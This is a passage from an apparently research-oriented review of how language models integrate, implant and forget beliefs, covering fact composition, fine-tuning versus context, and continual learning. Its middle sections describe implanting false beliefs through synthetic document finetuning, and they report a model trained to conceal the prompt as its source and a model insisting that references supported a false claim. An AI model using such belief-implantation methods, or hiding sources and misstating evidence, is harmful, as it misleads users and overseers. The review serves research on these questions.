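A model can also learn two facts and fail to combine them. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026), models learned who people's closest friends were and when everyone was born. They answered 97% of questions about single facts correctly, but failed when they had to give the birth date of someone's closest friend without writing out any steps. Practice on combined questions helped them answer new questions about people in the practice examples, but never about people who weren't in those examples.

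Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found much the same in three existing network designs. They then built a design that explicitly passes the linking item from one stage of processing to the next. Two of its three variants answered almost all such questions when training covered only the answers. When training covered every token, as it does for language models, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the model could still recall both facts.

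Planning the travel budget takes a chain like this, from the engineer's inspections to the pump housing factory to Izmir. Once a model writes "the engineer visits the pump housing factory twice a year", that link is in its context and it has to recall only one more fact. Written reasoning can therefore make up for much of this weakness, as long as the model recalls the inspections.

### The same text, learned and read

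Models that fail to reverse a fact they learned in training can usually reverse it when the sentence stating it is in their context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* by comparing Gemini 1.5 Flash fine-tuned on a set of documents with the same model given those documents in its context.

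With Berglund's celebrity facts in context, the model chose the right name for nearly every reversed question. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, because it always chose names that had appeared as answers during training. It was also much better at drawing logical conclusions from context than after fine-tuning, such as concluding from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. The fine-tuned model scored somewhat above chance on such problems, perhaps because word associations alone are enough to solve some of them.

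Context had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning when the facts were part of a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, and replaced the words with invented ones. Fine-tuning then did better than chance even on reversals. The researchers suggest that related facts can give a model another way to reach the answer. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings may be able to connect eagles to birds through the wings. When the documents gave only one fact about a category, both methods did poorly, so context had almost no advantage.

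Reading also has limits. Longer contexts made the model's answers worse, so for the largest sets of documents the researchers put only an eighth of the material into the context. Fine-tuning could match or exceed reading if the training text also included inferences a model had drawn from the documents.

### Latent learning

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, offers a general explanation. It starts from rat experiments that began in 1929. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the experimenters put them back in the maze later, this time hungry, they went quickly to the food. They had learned something before it was useful to them. Lampinen and colleagues argue that neural networks trained by gradient descent often fail to do this.

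Their formal sketch uses a text x, a task t and the correct response f(x, t). In training, the model sees the sequence

[x, t, f(x, t)]

There is also another task t′ that could apply to the same text, and the model has learned how to do t′ from other examples. The claim is that training on x with task t will not, in general, prepare the model to do t′ when x is no longer in its context. Suppose x is "Plato taught Aristotle":

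| Question | Sentence in context | Sentence seen only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Whom did Plato teach? (t) | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? (t′) | Correct | Usually wrong |

The three correct cells show that the model has learned the fact and can reverse such a sentence, but it can't recall the fact from its weights and reverse it at the same time. In the Hamburg example, x is the owner's remark about Izmir, t is the email the owner was drafting, and t′ is next year's travel budget.

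Lampinen and colleagues limit their claim about failures to generalise to specific information that matters to a task quite different from the one in which the model learned it. Training still teaches a model how to do a task on new material, and the model picks up associations that sometimes give the right answer to a question it has never seen.

One experiment tested this by training a model from scratch on 4,096 codebooks, each of which assigned codes to the same 40 symbols. The training data included full definitions of the codebooks and practice messages encoded with them. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in the practice messages. The trained model could recite the definition, and it could encode those symbols when the definition was in its context. Without the definition in context, it got almost none of them right. In this test, the model had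 to encode the symbols without first reciting the definition, which would have put it into the context.

Another experiment used 20,000 facts about 1,000 invented entities. The model was trained on 19,800 of them in both directions, which was ample evidence that the relations could be reversed, but it still failed to reverse the remaining 200. In a third experiment, an agent learned to find 15 of the 20 objects in a maze and passed the other five many times on the way. It was much worse at finding those five when they became the target.

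### Perfect retrieval and its limits

The researchers then trained and tested models that also received earlier records in their context. At least one record always contained the necessary information, and most of the experiments mixed in some irrelevant ones. These models did very well on the codebook and reversal tests that the other models had failed. The agents in the maze improved significantly, but were still far worse at finding the five untrained targets than the trained ones. Neither retrieving only irrelevant records nor training on more text produced these gains.

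Retrieval also depended on a skill the models had to learn through their weights. In the original reversal experiment, some training documents contained both a fact and its reverse, so the model could practise using one to predict the other. Without those documents, accuracy on the untrained reversals was about 12%, even with perfect retrieval. Removing the equivalent examples reduced codebook accuracy to about 6%. These results support the argument that a model's weights limit how much a note can help it. They don't show that each new fact has to go into the weights, because the same skill works for many facts.

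A bigger limitation is that the experimenters chose the records knowing which ones each question needed. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately avoided the problem of search. In the InMind tests, where the systems had to find the facts themselves, search accounted for most of the failures.

Suppose the search finds the right note with probability r, the model uses a note it has with probability c, and without the note it gets the answer from its weights with probability w. The chance of success is then

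rc + (1 − r)w

For a direct question about the factory's address, r might be 0.95 and c 0.85, so notes alone would succeed 81% of the time. For the travel budget, r might be only 0.15, so notes alone would succeed 13% of the time. A weight update that affected just one budget in five would do better, and the two together would succeed about 30% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why we can't tell which kind of memory integrates a belief better from an advantage for text in context alone. Training may still help where it works badly, if search works even worse there. Lampinen and colleagues also expect a system to benefit from several partly redundant methods.

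### Implanting a belief

The experiments above mostly test small inferences. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing belief integration by checking whether a model used a trained fact in practical tasks that didn't mention it. The paper defines belief depth by three properties: how widely the model applies a claim, whether it keeps the claim when challenged, and whether its internal signals for the claim resemble those for things it learned in the ordinary way.

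The study used 24 false facts, sorted by plausibility. It used false facts because they make it easy to see whether an answer relies on the false version or the true one.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Events before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
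| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each fact, the researchers wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. They then tried three ways to make Llama 3.3 70B believe the fact. One was prompting, in which another model wrote 20 persuasive instructions and the researchers placed the most effective one in the context.

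For mechanistic editing, the study used AlphaEdit, which treats a weight matrix as a lookup table. It finds the internal signal for a subject, such as the best temperature for baking a cake, and changes the matrix so that this signal leads to 450°F instead of 350°F.

In synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes many news articles, academic papers, textbook chapters and other documents that all presuppose the claim. The researchers generated 40,000 of these, each about 500 tokens long, mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web texts, and trained a LoRA adapter on the mixture.

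### Using the belief in other tasks

To test how far the false belief about baking temperature spread, Slocum and colleagues had the model write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The temperature affects the budget only through several steps, since hotter ovens may wear out sooner, much as the supplier's move affects travel costs.

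Prompting and synthetic documents both made the model apply the false facts in such tasks, though less reliably when the facts were egregiously false. A model that had learned the false law of gravity used it when estimating how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The beliefs also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

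Mechanistic editing did poorly, often changing one aspect or consequence of a fact and leaving the others alone. Researchers call the further changes that an edit should cause its "ripple effects". For instance, if gravity weakens with the cube of distance, either planetary orbits have to change or some other mechanism has to keep the year the same length. Redirecting one lookup doesn't produce these effects. Slocum and colleagues tried to produce them by turning every clause of the long description into a separate edit, but the model still didn't acquire a connected belief. Adding more rewordings of each edit didn't consistently improve the results.

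To score wide application, another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out answers that did not clearly fit either. A maintenance budget that ignored oven temperature would therefore be excluded instead of counting as a failure. The scores measure which version of a fact the model used when it clearly used one, but not how often it overlooked the fact. An instruction in the context did about as well as training, but the prompted model had the claim in its context every time, as if a search had always found it.

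### Keeping the belief under challenge

The two methods differed much more when Slocum and colleagues challenged the model. They told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim, and they had a second model argue against it over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it and argued back, except with some of the egregious falsehoods. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning made little difference.

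But even training on 40,000 documents didn't always make a model hold the same belief in every context. Some models used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The weights were the same in both tasks, and the inconsistency didn't come from a faulty search leaving something out of the context. In Elga and Rayo's access tables, solving a problem and criticising a text would be separate rows. The inconsistency is direct evidence that beliefs held in weights can be fragmented, at least when a new belief contradicts much of what the model learned before.

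Slocum and colleagues also examined the model's internal signals with probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false, whether the researchers had used prompting or synthetic documents. In a stricter test on a smaller model, they trained probes specifically to detect implanted falsehoods. These probes detected most of them, but missed all the implanted events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated earlier. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, since the probe may be picking up some peculiarity of the synthetic documents.

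News of a supplier's move is most like the plausible recent events, because little in the original training conflicts with it. If any kind of fact can be trained deeply into a model, this kind probably can.

### Why variety matters

The most useful result for an office assistant is that more varied training documents made the model much better at applying a belief to related tasks. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. The amount of variety hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions.

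An assistant trained on thousands of rewordings of "The pump housings come from Izmir" could therefore pass every test of recall and still budget for trips to Rotterdam. Training it on documents about customs, insurance and engineers' visits would probably work better. A person or model would have to choose those subjects before training, much as a memory system has to guess what will matter when it writes a note. But the trained models used their beliefs in tasks very different from the documents, so the developer wouldn't need to foresee every task.

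Implanting a belief also takes a lot of text. The beliefs usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Generating all 40,000 documents for a fact cost about $80 with one model and would have cost about $16 with a cheaper one, not counting training, while writing a note costs almost nothing.

Training can also make a fact spread too far. One model learned a false account of how Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, won approval. It then brought up the drug when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing web texts into the training data reduced such intrusions, as did starting every synthetic document with a special marker, which taught the model to bring up the subject mainly when it saw the marker. But the models still mentioned their implanted facts somewhat more often than the original model did. An assistant that mentioned Izmir in every document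 about suppliers would have integrated the fact no better than one that never mentioned it.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

Slocum and colleagues needed a new training run for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to get similar results from one run. They generated documents about thousands of false facts and placed each fact in a marked block of the prompt before the documents that presupposed it. After training, they put new facts in the block. The weight update was meant to change how the model treated any fact in the block, while the facts themselves stayed in the context.

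Sutradhar and Roger define the belief rate as the share of answers that act on a fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000, a gain of about 0.1 for each tenfold increase beyond 100. Their appendix gives lower figures for answers that meet this definition, about 0.54 with 100 facts and 0.76 with 4,000, so the 0.86 may include some answers that did name the prompt.

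The trained model also did nearly as well as models trained on a single fact when it had to work out consequences or make estimates, except with events after its training data ended. But when a user told it twice that its answer contradicted reliable sources, it kept its belief less often than a model trained on that fact, though more often than one that had only been prompted. A further stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for using facts without mentioning where they came from. This made it more persistent, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that it may have learned to hide the source without believing the fact any more strongly.

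An office assistant gives a better answer when it says "According to your note from March, the factory is now in Izmir" than when it presents the same fact as common knowledge. On a behavioral definition of belief, a model that acts on a fact and cites it believes it as much as one that acts on it silently. Counting answers that cite the prompt raises the figures considerably. In a smaller test, the original model acted on 30% of the prompted facts, but on only 8% without citing the prompt. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, reached about 90% after training, but no more than 20% without citing the prompt.

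These results suggest that developers can train a model to make fuller use of its context, as Engram did with notes. The facts would remain easy to change. But the method doesn't help a search find the note about Izmir when the owner asks for a travel budget.

### Resisting correction

In one of Sutradhar and Roger's tests, the prompt contained a false claim that Netflix was founded in 1998 in Los Gatos, California. The user objected twice, the second time saying that authoritative references contradicted the claim. The model replied that the references supported it. This counted as a success because the model had kept its belief.

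Keeping a belief under pressure is related to integrating it, but a model could do either without the other. It could apply a fact to every relevant task but drop it at the first objection, or defend it stubbornly but never use it when drawing up a budget. The two are related because a model that has learned supporting details along with a claim has more to say in its defence, and Slocum and colleagues' models often cited such details. When a model given a claim in its prompt abandons it under challenge, it usually returns to a different account that was in its weights all along. Its earlier answers came from the prompt, and the challenge shows that the model had never reconciled the two accounts.

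How far a belief should move depends on the evidence. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.95 to Izmir and 0.05 to the supplier having moved on to Gdańsk. If a user asks "Are you sure?", and users are equally likely to ask this whether or not the assistant is right, the probabilities should stay the same. Now suppose a signed notice of the move to Gdańsk arrives. Such a notice might have a 0.9 chance of appearing if the supplier has moved and a 0.01 chance if it hasn't. The probability of Gdańsk should then rise to

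(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.83

An assistant that keeps saying "Izmir" in both cases has failed to integrate the notice, while one that changes its answer in both can't hold a belief against pressure that comes without evidence. A good test would include both kinds of challenge and reward the model for telling them apart. In Slocum and colleagues' debates, the implanted facts were false, so a model that kept its belief was often resisting sound arguments. That shows the belief was strong, but such resistance would be a fault in an assistant that had learned something wrong.

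Some evidence also suggests that this kind of training is not sensitive enough to the quality of evidence. Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every synthetic document, stating that someone had inserted the document to make language models believe something false. The model could recognise the warning when asked about it, yet training still implanted all but the egregious claims about as strongly as it did without the warning. Changing how credible the people and institutions in the documents seemed also made little difference. The beliefs were stronger when many documents stated the claim clearly and agreed with one another.

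Coherence arguments call for beliefs that respond to evidence, so a belief that is deep because it resists evidence fails that standard. If the supplier moves from Izmir to Gdańsk, an assistant trained this way might keep defending the claim that it is in Izmir. The owner could correct a note in a minute, but correcting the weights would take another round of training.

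## How later weight updates disturb earlier beliefs

A later weight update can undo a belief that an earlier one taught, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This happened to the trained adapter in Fang and colleagues' tests. The owner in Hamburg could teach an assistant about Izmir in March and find in June that training on new carriers and tariffs has displaced that knowledge.

### Why new training changes old answers

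Ordinary fine-tuning calculates its gradient from the new text alone, but it changes weights that old answers also depend on. If g_new is the gradient for the new text and g_old is the gradient for something the model already knows, a small step has this effect:

change in old loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

The old answer improves if the two gradients point in similar directions and gets worse if they point in opposing directions. Suppose only two weights matter, with gradients g_new = (3, 1) and g_old = (−2, 1). Their dot product is −5, so a step with learning rate η = 0.01 raises the old loss by about 0.05. One such step does little harm, but fine-tuning may take thousands of steps.

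*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tested whether learning new facts makes a model less accurate on facts it already knew, or whether any fine-tuning would. The model's accuracy on known facts outside the training set reached 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned unfamiliar facts. When the researchers left the unfamiliar facts out of the training data, accuracy stayed stable.

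A model can answer wrongly about a fact it still stores. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, then on new people whose details resembled only those in one set. Recall of the other set collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered without further training on those biographies, and later declined slowly.

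The researchers explain this with a simplified memory in which every fact's input signal has a shared part and a part of its own. If α is the strength of the shared part, training on new facts at first moves the internal signals of all old facts together:

movement ≈ −α × average error on the new facts

This common shift makes the model favour answers like the new ones but hardly changes how the old facts differ from one another. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift becomes a hindrance and further training reverses it. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss.

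In their sequence of 20 invented facts, O'Neill and colleagues found related signs that forgotten facts may survive. In the 54 cases they examined, the model had learned a fact from repeated statements and later failed every question about it, but the original statement kept a median of 69% of the likelihood it had gained from training. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later. An assistant in this state might answer a question about a factory with the name of a carrier it learned about later. The researchers didn't show that the old facts could be recovered, so the remaining likelihood is only indirect evidence that they survived.

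### Backward transfer

If a model learns K tasks in order, and R(i, k) is its accuracy on task k after learning task i, then backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on the earlier tasks:

backward transfer = [Σ (R(K, k) − R(k, k))] / (K − 1)

where k runs over every task except the last. A negative result means that the model got worse at earlier tasks. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, trained Mistral-7B to classify news articles, then to classify opinions as positive or negative, and finally to extract information from text. Ordinary training gave these results:

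| Earlier task | Just after learning it | After the last task | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 82.03% | 55.47% | −26.56 |
| Opinions | 95.31% | 78.12% | −17.19 |

Backward transfer is therefore

(−26.56 − 17.19) / 2 ≈ −21.88 percentage points

In 83 of its 85 errors on the earlier tasks, the model gave a valid label, so the errors didn't come simply from forgetting the answer format.

Backward transfer has two weaknesses as a measure of belief. A model that never learned a task can score zero because it has no accuracy on that task to lose. The measure also penalises justified changes in belief unless the tester updates the correct answers. If the supplier moves from Izmir to Gdańsk, an assistant that rightly stops answering "Izmir" will score worse on a test that still counts "Izmir" as correct.

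### Constraints and replay

Many remedies try to stop an update from affecting old knowledge. Some remove any part of a training step that would raise the loss on saved examples, and others keep the new adapter from changing the weights along important directions. Replay instead mixes old examples into the new training data, so the gradient also reflects them. Ma and colleagues compared both approaches on the same three tasks.

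| Method | News, just learned → final | Opinions, just learned → final | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.0 → 55.5 | 95.3 → 78.1 | −21.88 |
| Penalty on changing important weights (Adapter-EWC) | 82.0 → 53.9 | 93.8 → 78.1 | −21.88 |
| Adapter kept away from fixed directions (CLoRA) | 82.8 → 50.0 | 93.8 → 91.4 | −17.58 |
| Adapter kept out of main directions of original weights (OPLoRA) | 85.9 → 74.2 | 93.0 → 70.3 | −17.19 |
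| Steps checked against saved examples (Task-GEM) | 82.0 → 68.8 | 95.3 → 77.3 | −15.62 |
| Replay of 10% | 82.0 → 81.3 | 93.8 → 92.2 | −1.17 |

Replay was the only method that preserved performance on both earlier tasks. CLoRA preserved performance on the opinion task but not on the news task. OPLoRA had a similar average, but it did better than CLoRA on news and worse on opinions. The experiment used only two random seeds, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

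Gradient constraints can fail to protect earlier beliefs even when every update obeys them. The saved examples may not represent everything the model had learned, and the old gradient goes out of date as the weights change. A step of finite size can also raise the old loss even if the gradient at its starting point predicts no change. Suppose the old loss is half the squared distance from the origin, and the model is at (1, 0), where the loss is 0.5. A step of 0.1 at right angles to the old gradient satisfies the constraint. After ten steps in that direction without recalculating the gradient, the model is at (1, 1) and the loss has doubled to 1.

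In another experiment, where the models learned to answer with code labels, all 8,192 updates satisfied the constraint, but the Mistral models kept only about 4% of their old answers. When the researchers instead applied the constraint to the gradient, before the optimiser converted it into a step, the Mistral models kept about 98% of their answers to the same questions, as many as with replay. On a stricter test with other old questions, they kept 55% with the constraint and 74% with replay.

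In two other experiments, however, replay lowered exact accuracy on separate sets of old questions, from 99% to 90% and from 98% to 75%, although some of the answers scored as wrong had the right content in a different form. Replay also needs a stock of old examples, which is a kind of external memory. If that stock still contains the supplier's old address, replay will train the assistant to answer "Rotterdam" again. Someone has to remove outdated examples first, and finding them all is the same problem as finding every belief that the move affects.

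The wording of later training material also affects how well a model retains earlier facts. O'Neill and colleagues found that after 20 facts, the model answered 1% of questions about earlier facts correctly if every fact came as a repeated statement, and 46% if each came with varied examples. A separate test showed that the later material was responsible. After ten later facts, accuracy on an earlier fact was 44–48% if the later facts came with varied examples and 8–9% if they came as repeated statements, regardless of how the model had learned the earlier fact. Varied examples also changed the weights less, which may explain part of the benefit. Restricting successive adapters to nearly separate directions made little difference. Accuracy on questions that required using a fact was 46.7% with the restriction and 44.4% without it.

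### A new fact among old conclusions

Besides causing forgetting, an update can make a model's beliefs inconsistent by replacing only some of them. Before any update, the assistant in Hamburg might say that the factory is in Rotterdam and that deliveries take two days. Both answers are out of date, but they are consistent with each other. After training on the new address, it might say that the factory is in Izmir but still say that deliveries take two days.

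Suppose it now gives Izmir a probability of 0.95 and accepts that a delivery from there has a 0.05 chance of arriving within two days. Even if every delivery from elsewhere arrived in time, the probability of a two-day delivery could be at most

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.10

If the assistant still gives it 0.8, its credences are incoherent. The update improved the accuracy of one answer but made the assistant's credences less coherent overall.

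Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* that edited models can contradict themselves within a single answer. After an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a model first said "Rome", then denied it and returned to Paris. With direct questions, Llama-3.1-8B contradicted the new fact in 4.1% to 29.3% of cases, depending on the editing method. When the researchers added questions that mentioned both the old and the new answer, the share of facts with at least one such contradiction rose to as much as 47.3%.

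They also made an unedited model begin its answer with the new fact, and it went on to contradict that fact in up to 95.6% of cases. They take this as proof that isolated edits are inherently flawed, but the unedited model had never learned the new fact, so its return to the old one is unsurprising. More usefully, a short story explaining the change cut the contradiction rate to 6.6%. When they trained models to answer as if the story were in context, contradictions fell to 4.4–11.9% in the main test, and the models answered up to 75.3% of two-step questions correctly. Training text about the supplier should therefore probably explain that the factory moved, instead of only giving its new address.

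After an update, a model can also still give the outdated answer to some wordings of a question. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) reports that, after a single LoRA update, Qwen-3-4B still gave the old answer to between 3.6% and 9.8% of reworded questions. After a series of updates, old knowledge appeared in 17.1% of cases. These tests reworded the question about the changed fact, so they don't measure how many related beliefs, such as delivery times, stayed the same.

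### Eight methods on four kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways for a model to learn over time. Most of its experiments use a small model, Qwen3-8B, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The model learns in stages, and each method carries its prompt, weights or other memory into the next.

| Method | What changes | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
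| GEPA | Prompt | Rewrites the instructions and keeps versions that score well |
| ACE | Prompt | Adds and edits entries in a written playbook |
| SFT | All weights | Trains on correct answers |
| SDFT | All weights | Trains the model to match a teacher's probabilities |
| GRPO | All weights | Tries several answers and makes the better ones more likely |
| SDPO | All weights | Trains on pairs of its own better and worse answers |
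| Cartridges | A block of stored internal signals | Condenses study material into the block and loads it before each question |
| In-place TTT | Some weights | Adjusts them for each input and then resets them |

When the tasks changed from using software tools to finance and then to biology, GEPA improved quickly on finance but lost almost all of that gain after the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. Answers in the wrong format scored zero, so some of the losses may reflect formatting errors more than lost knowledge.

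To test gradual change, the model read company reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall in the next 30 days. SDFT raised accuracy on future years from near 50% to about 62%, while Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58%. GRPO got worse, probably because share prices are noisy and often reward bad reasoning.

The fourth setting involved chains of tasks in web applications, where each step depended on the results of earlier ones. It included only two of the eight methods, ACE and SFT, on models of different sizes. On three-step chains in an email application, ACE raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%, and SFT raised Qwen3-8B's from zero to 40.0%.

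### When only some facts change

The remaining setting most closely resembles the supplier's move. The researchers compared four monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026, and trained the model on 500 changed facts at each of three stages. They then tested it on 50 other changed facts and 50 that had stayed the same. A good method should learn the changed facts without disturbing the unchanged ones.

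SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, and SDPO's fell by less. GEPA had the highest scores on changed facts, 0.18 after the first stage and 0.24 after the third, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO did best among the methods that train weights. It averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model across the three stages and improved on changed facts without a matching loss on unchanged ones. Cartridges and In-place TTT had little effect on changed facts.

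GEPA's result shows that old beliefs can be damaged even without a weight update. GEPA changes only the prompt, but the model reads that prompt before every question, so text added for one fact can affect answers about another. A note retrieved only for some questions would have fewer chances to interfere. None of the eight methods searched a store of notes, so the comparison doesn't show whether retrieval would have done better.

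The SDFT result needs more caution because the study changed the method's teacher. In the original design, the teacher is the same model with a worked example in its context. The study instead used the model from the previous stage, which pulls the student back towards its old answers. This could make new facts harder to learn, so the result shouldn't count against the original design.

The test was also noisy, because many Wikipedia edits only change formatting and the scoring gave no partial credit. The study's appendix repeats the test with cleaner facts, new questions and partial credit. In that version, SDFT and SDPO didn't lose accuracy on unchanged facts, and GRPO's score on them stayed level. SFT and SDFT failed to learn the changed facts. GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 on changed facts in the last stage; for SDPO, the untrained model's score was 0.17.

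The original fall from 0.30 to 0.15, only seven or eight of the 50 unchanged facts, is therefore weak evidence that SDFT damages old beliefs. GRPO's small advantage is better supported because it appears in both versions. Both versions use direct questions whose answer is a single item, such as a city's twin town, and don't test whether a changed fact affects any other belief.

### Memories that should fade

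Some beliefs should disappear without any new fact to replace them. An assistant that learns that the engineer is in Izmir this week shouldn't still say so next month. In *Some Memories Must Fade*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) simulated 909 users over two to four years, with facts that lasted from a day to ten years. None of the continual-learning methods they tested ever answered "Unknown" after a fact had expired, though the best gave the right value for 82% of the facts that were still valid.

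Their alternative stores memories in an adapter with 32 small components. Each related group of facts uses two of them, which gives 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 possible pairs. A small controller decides whether to store a fact, how strongly and for how long. Each component then fades at its own rate:

strength after t days = original strength × e^(−t/τ)

After a month, about 30% of the strength remains with τ = 25 days, and about 98% with τ = 1,600 days. A separate adapter learns to answer "Unknown" when the remaining trace is weak.

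On 15 new users, this system's accuracy averaged 0.56 across five kinds of memory. The best continual-learning method scored 0.42, and retrieval with a similar amount of computation scored 0.50. Training the retrieval system to manage its notes raised its score to 0.55. Given the correct information about how long each fact would last, retrieval scored 0.64 with the same small model and 0.82 with a much larger one. Knowing which facts had expired therefore mattered more than whether the system kept them in notes or weights.

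The adapter was worst at keeping long-lived facts, answering only about a third of questions about them correctly while they were still valid. The main cause was that when a new memory used the same component as an older one, it replaced that component's rate of fading. If each group received a random pair of components, two groups would share at least one about 12% of the time (61 in 496). After ten other groups had stored something, the chance that both of a fact's components were untouched would be only about 27%. Adding 32 components reserved for long-lived facts raised accuracy on those facts from 0.33 to 0.70 with an idealised way of assigning components, but doubled the adapter's size.

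### Updating only a few memory slots

Another way to limit damage is to change only the small part of the network that a new fact needs. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced one block in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of one million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both made of trainable weights. For each token, the model compares its internal signal with the keys in four lookups and combines the values of the 32 closest matches from each.

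Updating every slot that a new fact activates would still cause forgetting, because many of those slots also help with grammar or general knowledge. The method therefore scores each slot by

(slot's share of all reads for the new text) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

where N is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison and n is the number of those that also read the slot. With N = 1,000, a slot with 0.5% of the reads that appears in nine ordinary batches scores about 0.023. A slot with 2% of the reads that appears in all 1,000 scores zero. Training then changes only the values in the highest-scoring slots, 500 of them in the main test.

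After the model learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 89% with full fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues report that the sparse method learned at least as much as the others, but *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* found that it learned less in a smaller model, raising accuracy on medical exam questions by only 2.5 percentage points. LoRA and full fine-tuning raised accuracy more but also caused more forgetting. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) tried another rule for choosing which memory slots to update and found that the balance between learning and forgetting depended on the task.

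This protection also limits where the model can use a new fact, because a question can benefit from the fact only if it activates at least one of the updated slots. Lin and colleagues found that different wordings of a fact typically shared 100 to 500 slots with the question about it, so the model could usually answer direct questions. But a request for a travel budget might activate none of the slots that contain the news about Izmir, so the model would again have to select the fact, even though it is in the weights.

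*EngramEdit* (2026) tested this dependence in another model with addressable memory. After 2,000 edits, the researchers switched off the updates related to each edited fact, and 5,228 of 5,850 previously successful answers (89%) failed. The edits had mostly stayed in the places that stored them.

### A separate adapter for each memory

Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Knowledge Injection in Gated LLMs*, separate memories more completely. Their system, MEGa, trains one LoRA adapter for each event and stores a vector that summarises the event. When a question arrives, a gate compares its vector q with each stored vector Kᵢ and sets the strength of each adapter:

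gᵢ = e^(β q·Kᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(β q·Kⱼ)

model weights = W + Σ gᵢAᵢBᵢ

This is retrieval by similarity, but the search returns adapters instead of notes. The search selected the right adapter for 85.0% of questions about fictional people and 87.8% of questions about news events. As MEGa stored more memories, its remaining losses came mainly from the gate, and better vectors reduced them. A memory stored this way, like a note, can be intact but missing from an answer.

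*Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) also uses a gate to control which stored facts affect an answer. Adding 200 facts left old answers almost unchanged. But the test used the same questions for storing and retrieving the facts, so it couldn't show whether the gate would select those facts for other tasks.

### How much separation costs

A model can still combine separate memories. Pan and colleagues asked questions that required knowledge of two events, and compared MEGa with a model trained on all the events together. The table shows percentage accuracy after 50 events.

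| Method | People, one event | People, two events | News, one event | News, two events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEGa | 72.5 | 49.6 | 78.0 | 70.4 |
| All weights, all events together | 54.8 | 54.4 | 76.9 | 75.2 |
| LoRA, one event after another | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

MEGa scored within five points of joint training on questions that needed two events. But needing a second event lowered MEGa's score by about 23 points on people and 8 on news, while joint training lost less than two points on either. Keeping events separate prevented most of the forgetting but made facts harder to combine.

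MEGa also needed a softer gate for these questions. Suppose two relevant memories match a question with scores of 5 and 3. With β = 1, the setting for ordinary questions, the gate splits its strength between them 88% to 12%. With β = 0.1, the setting for combined questions, the split is 55% to 45%. The softer gate lets both memories contribute, but it also admits more irrelevant ones. The researchers chose the setting in these experiments, whereas an assistant would have to work out for itself when a task needs several memories.

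A language model wrote each combined question from the two events it required, so the wording probably gave the gate something to match. The Hamburg travel budget would give it much less to match. Reasoning might help, as it does with notes. When MEGa first wrote out the relevant event and then answered from that text, accuracy on questions about one event rose from 72.5% to 80.7% for people and from 78.0% to 84.7% for news. A memory layer might also help because it performs a new lookup for every token. If the model wrote "visits to the pump housing factory" while planning the budget, those words might activate the slots about Izmir. None of these studies tested such a case.

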